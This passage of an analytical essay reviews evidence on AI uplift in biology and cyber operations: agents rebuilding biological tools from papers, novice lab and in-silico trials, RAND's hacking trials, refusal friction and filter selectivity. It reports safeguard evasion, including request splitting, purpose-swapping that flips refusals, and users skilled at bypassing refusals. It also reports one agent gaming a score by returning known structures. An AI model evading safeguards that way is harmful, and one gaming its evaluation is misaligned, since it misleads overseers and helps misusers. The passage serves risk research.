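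Vagueness also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies' statement. Like Milgrom's buyer, investors who did not know which algorithms were affected had some reason to assume the worst. Saying early on what was not affected might have calmed them, but it would have given away another hint.

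Anthropic handled an earlier discovery differently. In July 2026 it described in detail how Claude Mythos Preview had helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of the cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing the details therefore put nobody at immediate risk, and it let other cryptographers check the work. HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the next day.

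The December statement gives no date or condition for releasing the rest. Migration to the new standards would remove most of the reason for secrecy, but perhaps not all. If any of the weaknesses affects encryption rather than only signatures, someone who has stored old messages could still decrypt them years after everyone has migrated.

### Cheaper reconstruction by AI

Even when nobody else has the missing part, a capable reader may be able to rebuild it from public information. This used to take scarce expertise. Retraining AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took dozens of academics. AI agents are making such work easier. In *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), they reimplemented entire programs without access to the original source code.

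The UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio tested whether AI coding agents can use a published paper to rebuild a biological AI tool, a specialized model that predicts or designs molecules. Some developers publish a paper about such a tool but keep its code private, either to sell it or to limit misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that safeguards on access to the original tool may not achieve much if others can rebuild it from the paper.

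Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, chose three tools of increasing complexity:

- a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which they do not name;
- ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given structure;
- RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures, and which they tested on only one of its functions.

They gave the task to four AI agents, based on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Claude Fable 5 refused it. Each agent had the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. In half of the attempts, the agent received only the abstract of the tool's paper, and in the other half it received the whole paper. They ran three attempts per combination, 72 in all.

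The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one standard measure. The table averages the agents' results. The RFdiffusion3 average excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 100% but returned known structures instead of building a tool that generates new ones.

| Tool | Score with abstract only | Score with full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
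| Closed-source design tool | 101% | 100% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 85% | 92% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | 7% | 14% | $31.24 |

With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% on ProteinMPNN and Qwen3.8-2.4T averaged 76.7%. The agents concentrated on the one measure that counted, so a score above 100% doesn't mean the new tool was better overall. The best genuine attempt on RFdiffusion3 reached 60%, and its structures were much less varied than natural proteins. The researchers do not count any attempt on that tool as an unequivocal success.

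The small difference between the two columns is the most relevant result for levels of detail. Giving the agents a whole paper instead of an abstract raised the ProteinMPNN average by less than eight percentage points and made no clear difference for the other tools. If we take this result at face value, a developer who published only the abstract would have gained almost no protection.

But the agents may have known more than what was in the abstract. ProteinMPNN's paper and code have been public since 2022, and an AI judge found signs that agents recalled details of it in 17 of 24 attempts. An agent that recalled such details had a second source, like a GPS receiver that got corrections to the degraded signal. The judge found such signs in only 3 of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool, so that result is better evidence about withheld code. But its measure, the share of generated molecules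 that are chemically valid, is weak. All four agents scored nearly perfectly on it, and a valid molecule need not do anything useful.

The failures on RFdiffusion3 are also hard to interpret. When the researchers ran its published training code for the same 12 hours, it scored zero, while ProteinMPNN's published code reached 89% under the same conditions. The agents may therefore have lacked computing time rather than information. Someone with more time and better hardware might rebuild RFdiffusion3, the more complex tool, but larger tools would cost much more to train.

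Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that "withholding code does not by itself assure control over access" to what a tool can do. They suggested that developers may need to be more careful about what they publish, but were unsure of the right response. They also warned that re-creation could "weaken" managed access, their name for trusted access to dual-use tools. In their abstract on the Institute's website, they wrote "invalidate" instead. "Weaken" fits the evidence better, because the agents reproduced selected functions of two fairly simple tools and failed on the third.

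The researchers also gave the agents the training data, which an outsider might not have. If a developer keeps its data private as well as its code, an agent cannot deduce the data from a paper and may be unable to collect it for tens of dollars. The researchers therefore recommended further work on controlling access to sensitive data. Such controls would not help with tools whose training data are already public, and, as with the H5N1 papers, they would require a way to get the data to scientists who need them.

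## Measuring uplift in biology

AI agents can rebuild a biological design tool entirely on a computer, but growing cells or producing a virus also takes hands-on laboratory work. Researchers have measured novices' uplift in both kinds of work by comparing volunteers who had AI models and the internet with volunteers who had only the internet. The largest trial in a physical laboratory found no significant difference in how many participants finished, but a study of computer-based biology tasks found a large gain.

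### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone, four hours a day, for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which normally screen out dangerous exchanges, were off.

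The tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The core workflow consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Volunteers received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

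| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core workflow, so one more success in the model group would have nearly closed the gap. The clearest sign of a benefit was that the model group succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 volunteers who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group completed that task. The difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons, and a few of those will look significant by chance.

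The lack of a significant difference in the core workflow is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core workflow, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Fewer people finished the workflow in the model group than in the internet group, but the estimate is above 1 because the analysis also draws on the separate tasks. Multiplying the internet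 group's 6.6% success rate by the workflow interval gives a range of about 4.6% to 15.5%. The models may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. A second analysis that accounted for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

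### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core workflow. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most, with medians of 30% and 40%.

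The same people had put the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, by accident or on purpose, at 0.3%. After learning the results, they lowered it to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them. So they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. That seems reasonable, since an outbreak also depends on motive, materials and much else that a model does not supply.

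### Wrong advice

Both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Volunteers who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text cannot teach. Another is that the models' text was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND that supports the second explanation for at least one task. The team read the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why so few had assembled the DNA.

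According to the original data, 60 people in the model group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and only 12 then succeeded. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and, according to their notebooks, later used them, so problems at the bench may explain fewer of the failures than these counts suggest.

| Stage reached in the DNA task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
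| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen materials or a method that could not have worked. The other 17 chose correctly but still failed. The success rate at the bench among those who chose correctly was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) that the original data implied. The rate might have been lower if everyone had chosen correctly, because these 29 people were probably more capable or careful than the rest.

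Choosing the materials took no manual skill and could be done at a computer, where one would expect a language model to be most useful, yet the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. This is plausible, but better advice still has to lead to better work at the bench. Before the reanalysis, forecasters expected only 7% of the group using a model to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

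In information design terms, a model that is sometimes wrong sends an unintentionally garbled signal. By Blackwell's theorem, having the model cannot hurt someone who also has the internet and knows how reliable the model is, but it may hurt a novice who can't tell good advice from bad. This may be why the group with access to the model did no better at assembling DNA.

These mistakes also acted as an unplanned safeguard. The novices had models without safety classifiers, and some failed because the models were not good enough. That protection disappears as models improve, even if no developer changes its rules.

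### Larger gains at a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the main computer-based study with SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight sets. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single programming task under one of these two conditions.

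The paper's abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so there is little doubt that the models helped with these tasks.

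Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. However, the experts could not use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Experts still did better on the fourth test, in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with models.

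The best model alone scored 49% on that molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices who used models. It also outscored them on most sets where the researchers could compare the two. The novices often checked the models' answers or hesitated between models that disagreed, and they may have rejected correct answers.

The models in this study kept their usual safeguards, unlike those in the Active Site trial. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants still had little difficulty getting dual-use information. This figure comes from software that read participants' written comments. It counts everyone who didn't indicate difficulty with safeguards, including anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it. Some participants had experience testing language models, which would have made refusals easier to overcome. The models date from mid-2025, before Anthropic introduced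 stricter biology filters with Claude Fable 5.

The figure still counts against those safeguards, because participants' scores rose sharply while the safeguards were on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but misleading answer often deters people better than a refusal, which lets a determined user know to look elsewhere. That may be true of someone who intends harm, but a legitimate user would also be misled and might act on the answer.

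### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller laboratory trial, with more encouraging results for the model tested, OpenAI's o1. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had o1.

| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
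|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Made the intended product, according to a later test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With five people in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to narrow those differences.

The researchers' observations are more informative than the scores. Participants complained that o1's answers were often too detailed and that searching through them slowed their work. In early runs with a different version of ChatGPT, volunteers lost time looking for buttons that did not exist on their equipment. The researchers suggest that refusing to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment could limit misuse. Such a rule would distinguish poorly between legitimate and malicious users, because a student new to the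 laboratory needs the same instructions as a novice who means harm.

### Why the laboratory results were weaker

Active Site's laboratory study and Scale AI's computer-based study both used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the larger gain in the computer-based study. Safeguards cannot explain it either, because they were on in that study and partly off in the laboratory study.

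Part of the explanation is that experts wrote the computer questions, so a novice could give them to a model unchanged. In the laboratory, the novice had to notice that something was wrong, describe it to the model, and judge whether the reply made sense. Hong and colleagues suspect this is one reason high benchmark scores overstate how much models help beginners.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long project, just as refusals do. If a model scores 80% on a test and is equally accurate in practice, a novice who needs five independent pieces of advice from it has only a 33% chance that all five are right.

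Researchers disagree most about the remaining part, hands-on skill. The Los Alamos team argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Hong and colleagues think watching a demonstration may be better than reading text for learning techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination. This would fit their volunteers' preference for YouTube. Their trial left out much of what a real project requires. Volunteers did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, the DNA task was simpler than usual, and they never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

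Jia, Bostock and Mak take the other side in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on SecureBio scientists' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. Basic hands-on techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have, including secondary-school students who enter biology competitions.

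Those students usually have teachers and teammates, so their success does not show what a person can learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. About four in five volunteers learned to measure liquids accurately. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed at this task, which is reputed to depend on tacit skill. But only about one in seven volunteers produced the virus within the eight weeks, so competence in basic techniques was not enough to produce it in that time.

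Brent and McKelvey argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Neither laboratory trial tested that claim directly. The volunteers were paid to work in scheduled sessions and could not study at home, whereas someone determined to misuse a model could keep working for months.

Expert judgment remains difficult for AI as well. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratories' actual decisions. A novice could not rely on such an agent to run a project, but it might help a scientist who can recognize its bad suggestions.

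Novices may therefore be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, argues that AI will help experts first, so a trial of novices would detect a dangerous capability late. Both arguments fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of capability, and most of the Active Site volunteers may have been below it.

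### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run uplift trials, most of which assess written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked for published trials at seven companies and listed only one, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Outside graders scored the plans. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift in such trials and the results contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

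Anthropic lists a virology uplift trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and it ran another for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports average scores that ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent. Participants using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so a plan could score much higher than another and still fail.

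In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes a similar judgment about well-resourced groups using the model without safeguards. The September *System Card* (2026) for the next version concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

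These judgments do not contradict the Active Site results, because they concern models about a year newer and, in part, users with more skill and money. They are also the company's risk assessments, which combine several kinds of evidence, rather than the result of one laboratory experiment. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained why such experiments lag behind new models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

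To measure the effect of safeguards, a trial would have to compare people using the same model with and without them. None of the trials described above did this. Active Site and Anthropic compared the internet with a model that had some or all safeguards removed, while Scale AI compared the internet with models that had safeguards. Subtracting one study's result from another's wouldn't isolate the effect of safeguards, because the tasks and participants also differed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two levels of safeguards, so a trial could make such a comparison with existing products.

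### Access and level of detail

Such a comparison would still not isolate level of detail, because safeguards also include refusals and blocked requests. All the trials varied access to models, so they measured the combined effect of everything the models offered, from general explanations to troubleshooting. OpenAI's biology tests of safe-completions varied the kind of answer, but nobody tried to use the answers.

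The trials still put a rough limit on what coarser answers could prevent, because leaving out detail can't remove more than the full gain from access. For the core workflow in the Active Site trial, the top of the interval is a gain of about nine percentage points. If the true gain was close to zero, coarser answers from those models would have done almost nothing to protect people from novices like these. They would also have taken very little away from students with the same skills, because those students gain about as much from the same help as misusers do.

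Some beginners might do better with a less detailed answer. The Los Alamos volunteers could not ignore the detail they didn't need, so shorter answers might have helped them more.

It also matters which part of the help produced the gain. In the Active Site trial, the model group started more tasks and requested materials sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the internet group's. This may be because the models gave people general orientation, such as which approaches exist and what to look up. A coarser answer would usually still provide that orientation.

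In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 40% chance of starting a project and, once it has started, a 10% chance of finishing it, so the overall chance of success is 4%. A general answer raises the chance of starting to 80%. A detailed answer does the same and also raises the chance of finishing.

| Chance of finishing with detail | No answer | General answer | Detailed answer | Share of the gain that a general answer gives |
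|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% | 8% | 12% | Half |
| 60% | 4% | 8% | 48% | One-eleventh |

If detail adds little at the later stages, a general answer already provides much of the uplift, and the assumption that high-level answers are harmless is wrong. If detail adds a lot, withholding it prevents most of the uplift. The Active Site results fit either case because no group received only general answers. Volunteers also obtained step-by-step instructions for growing cells, so their early lead may have come from detail.

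The Scale AI study offers indirect evidence on both sides. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But the researchers' analysis of the written answers suggests that correcting major errors raised scores more than explanation did. If so, a policy that leaves out instructions but allows troubleshooting would fail to prevent much of the uplift. The analysis is only suggestive because it relied on a language model to classify the texts.

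Access to models made no significant difference on one set of tasks in that study. Participants scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so the models had less to add. Some model refusals and an omission in the instructions also affected this set.

Reilly and colleagues came closest to testing orientation alone, in an experiment on AI agents. They found that agents that had failed to choose the right next experiment often had the necessary knowledge, and that a one-sentence hint could elicit it. For a reader who already knows the field, a sentence with no operational detail may supply most of what is missing, though a novice might not know what to do with it.

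## Measuring uplift in cyber operations

RAND's 2025 trial found that chatbots gave little uplift in hacking, though one might expect AI to help novices more with hacking than with growing viruses, which requires laboratory work. A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved all of them.

### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice challenges. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete simulated attack.

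Effects on finishing a whole chain were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The clearest differences were these:

| Gain from AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

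An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. If 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and 30% of those without it finished, the 95% interval for an 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The difference between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

The speed figures, which were not significant either, cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish instead of giving up, including them would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

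Aguirre and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI narrows the gap between skill levels. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite result from a hacking competition in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The organizers did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways. Directing an early agent may also have taken more skill than asking a chatbot questions.

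### Onboarding uplift

AI helped the novices in RAND's trial most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than "execution" uplift, which helps equally throughout. The Active Site volunteers with AI also started more of their laboratory tasks.

An early gain can be large and still add little to the number of people who finish. In this invented example, a chain has five questions, and a participant must answer each one to reach the next:

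| Effect of AI | Success on first question | Success on each later question | Whole chain completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 6.5% |
| Onboarding only | 75% | 60% | 9.7% |
| Execution only | 50% | 75% | 15.8% |

The onboarding gain of 25 points on the first question adds only about three points to the completion rate, which is probably too small to detect in a trial with 157 people. A gain of 15 points on every later question more than doubles the completion rate.

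Onboarding could matter more outside a trial, where nobody has recruited the participants. If AI led ten times as many people to attempt an attack and their success rate stayed the same, the number of successful attacks would also increase tenfold. RAND therefore recommends that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for more persistent attackers.

This result is awkward for anyone relying on less detailed answers, because those answers usually still explain where to begin. However, the gain may have come from exact instructions, as may the Active Site volunteers' early lead.

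### Refusals as friction

Of the roughly 78 participants with AI, half (about 39) met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say that this made participants less efficient.

These figures measure friction, the extra effort of getting an answer. They don't show how many more people would have finished without the safeguards, because no group used the same models with the safeguards off. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, since people who got further probably asked more sensitive questions. The number of follow-ups also doesn't show what someone finally learned, because a third attempt might have produced the full answer, a vague one or nothing useful.

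As in the biology trials, no group received only general answers, so the results don't show what coarser answers would have prevented.

Friction alone may do little to stop a patient attacker. If each follow-up takes two minutes, three take six minutes of an eight-hour session. That delay could matter more to a defender responding to a break-in. RAND's participants often met refusals while carrying out simulated attacks, so Scale Labs goes too far in arguing that refusals are a security asymmetry because attackers face no equivalent constraints. However, an attacker can switch to an open-weight model that refuses less.

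No published trial appears to have varied only the safeguards while people attempted real tasks. The closest work, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), uses biology benchmarks instead of people. It separates refusals by a model's provider from the effects of a filter added afterward, which could warn, redact or refuse. It measures selectivity, which is how much more often a system intervened on dual-use requests than on similar benign ones.

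Two of six combinations of model and filter passed Mahato's main test. Both used the same Claude Opus model, and the provider's own refusals accounted for a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. Adding the filter lowered this by 4.3 points in one case and did not change it in the other. Someone who looked only at the final results would have credited the filters with selectivity that came from the provider's refusals. In a further test on 104 new pairs of questions, both combinations were still selective, but neither could meet a 20% limit on interventions in benign requests.

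Mahato also tried to check what dangerous information remained in the answers. None of the automated graders passed the reliability tests, even after 7,200 judgments. A developer can therefore count how often a model redacts an answer without knowing whether the redaction removed anything dangerous. Mahato makes no claim about what people could do with the answers.

### The retest with agents

RAND returned to the same challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published in June. This time the researchers used Claude Code, an agent that can write programs, run them and respond to the results, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

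The human participants had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot. The results were therefore out of date soon after the last participant finished, before RAND published them in May.

The models in the later test were newer and could also act instead of only giving advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, that length would have grown a little more than threefold between August 2025, the date of the chatbots in the trial, and April 2026.

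The retest also wasn't an uplift trial, because RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. If so, a novice's uplift on the harder challenges is close to 100 percentage points. The inference is reasonable for a set challenge with a clear goal, though a novice would have more to decide in a real attack. In one case, an agent built on a different model's progress, so its time and cost understate what a fresh attempt would take.

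RAND's practice systems were vulnerable, and nobody was defending them. The AI Security Institute has since used a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

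GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra worked without human help, so the user's skill hardly mattered. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards and that the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. These tests cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

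### Limiting answers and limiting actions

When an AI agent carries out a task, the user no longer needs the operational detail, just as a locksmith's customer doesn't need to know how the lock works. Leaving that detail out of the text therefore prevents much less harm, and which actions the agent is allowed to take matters more.

This also takes the problem outside the standard model of information design, because the agent acts on the user's behalf. The attack could succeed even if the agent's final message were only "done", which would rank below any detailed report under Blackwell's theorem.

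Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* summarizes the framework by Linder and colleagues. One of its five measures is how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully. In the main example, three leading models refused a request when the user stated one purpose and complied when the user stated another, although the requested actions were identical. Experts gave weight to the fact that a model that complied would carry out core steps of an attack, not just describe them.

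The framework weighs such contributions against the benefit to defenders and the number of legitimate users who ask for the same thing. A very strict policy might allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular warns that this would probably block much useful defensive work. For now, experts also have to rate the requests by hand, relying on judgment rather than measurement.

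Limits on actions can also come in levels. For example, Anthropic lets ordinary users use a model to look for software flaws but not to develop exploits for them. Unlike a question about how locks fail, an action often has a specific target, so a developer can ask whether the user has permission to act on it, as Anthropic does for Red Team Access.

But permission is hard to verify when the agent runs on the user's own computer, and a program that anyone can download has no single owner to ask. Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking requests, as they did in the GTG-1002 incident. Irregular therefore considers limits on single requests necessary but insufficient without controls on the wider system. These limits do not bind anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

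Agents can also make coarse answers less protective by restoring what was left out, as they did with some biological design tools. A misuser could take a general answer from a model that withholds details and have a less restricted agent work out the rest by trial and error.

### What graded answers can still do

CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) analyzed ten months of use at a security company, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Most concerned routine, low-risk work such as interpreting technical data, editing text and analyzing malicious code. Many of these questions could be answered just as usefully without attack instructions, but analyzing malicious code requires specifics. The data show what analysts wanted from the model but don't measure how much it improved their work.

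Explanation can also be used to teach. In *EduSOC* (2026), 50 students trained in a simulated security center with AI incident responders. Their average confidence in doing such work rose from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose in all three groups of students, but knowledge improved significantly mainly among the postgraduates, so some students may have become more confident without learning much. The study also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the exercise, because it only compared the same students before and after training.

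General advice can be very useful to defenders. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic urged organizations to install patches faster, require multi-factor authentication, and keep thorough logs. An attacker learns almost nothing new from this advice, and the last two measures help even against flaws that nobody has patched. A network administrator can follow it without knowing how any attack works.

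### Measured gains to defenders

The strongest trial evidence on defenders comes from late 2025. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing information or installing something harmful). The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to work without the agent, to see its verdicts and explanations, or to receive emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

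Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never review emails it labels harmless. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the ratio fell to 3.1. In that condition, analysts with the agent caught 70% of malicious emails and those without it caught 79%, although chance could explain the difference.

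In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the agent's sorting, which spared analysts from reading most of the harmless emails. About 17% came from seeing its verdicts and explanations. So defenders in this trial also gained mostly from work the system did for them. If other defensive work is similar, strict limits on actions could harm defenders more than strict limits on text.

The agent also made analysts less careful in one respect. Bono tested this by labeling some malicious emails as harmless. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those without the agent missed 17%. Analysts with the agent were less ready to accept its verdict when it called an email malicious, and they spent longer on malicious emails than analysts without it.

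Evidence from 2026 consists mostly of counts and benchmarks. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The models were tested on different versions of Firefox, and the effort may have differed too. Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

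Repairs lagged even for the most serious flaws. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them (about 14%). Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Business customers using a different Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. How much defenders gain thus depends on both who controls the software and how well the model finds flaws.

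*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, reports that participants in a UK government pilot found 407 weaknesses, some of them critical. It cautions that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because staff still had to decide what to repair first and review the changes. The government plans a second phase with more departments and models.

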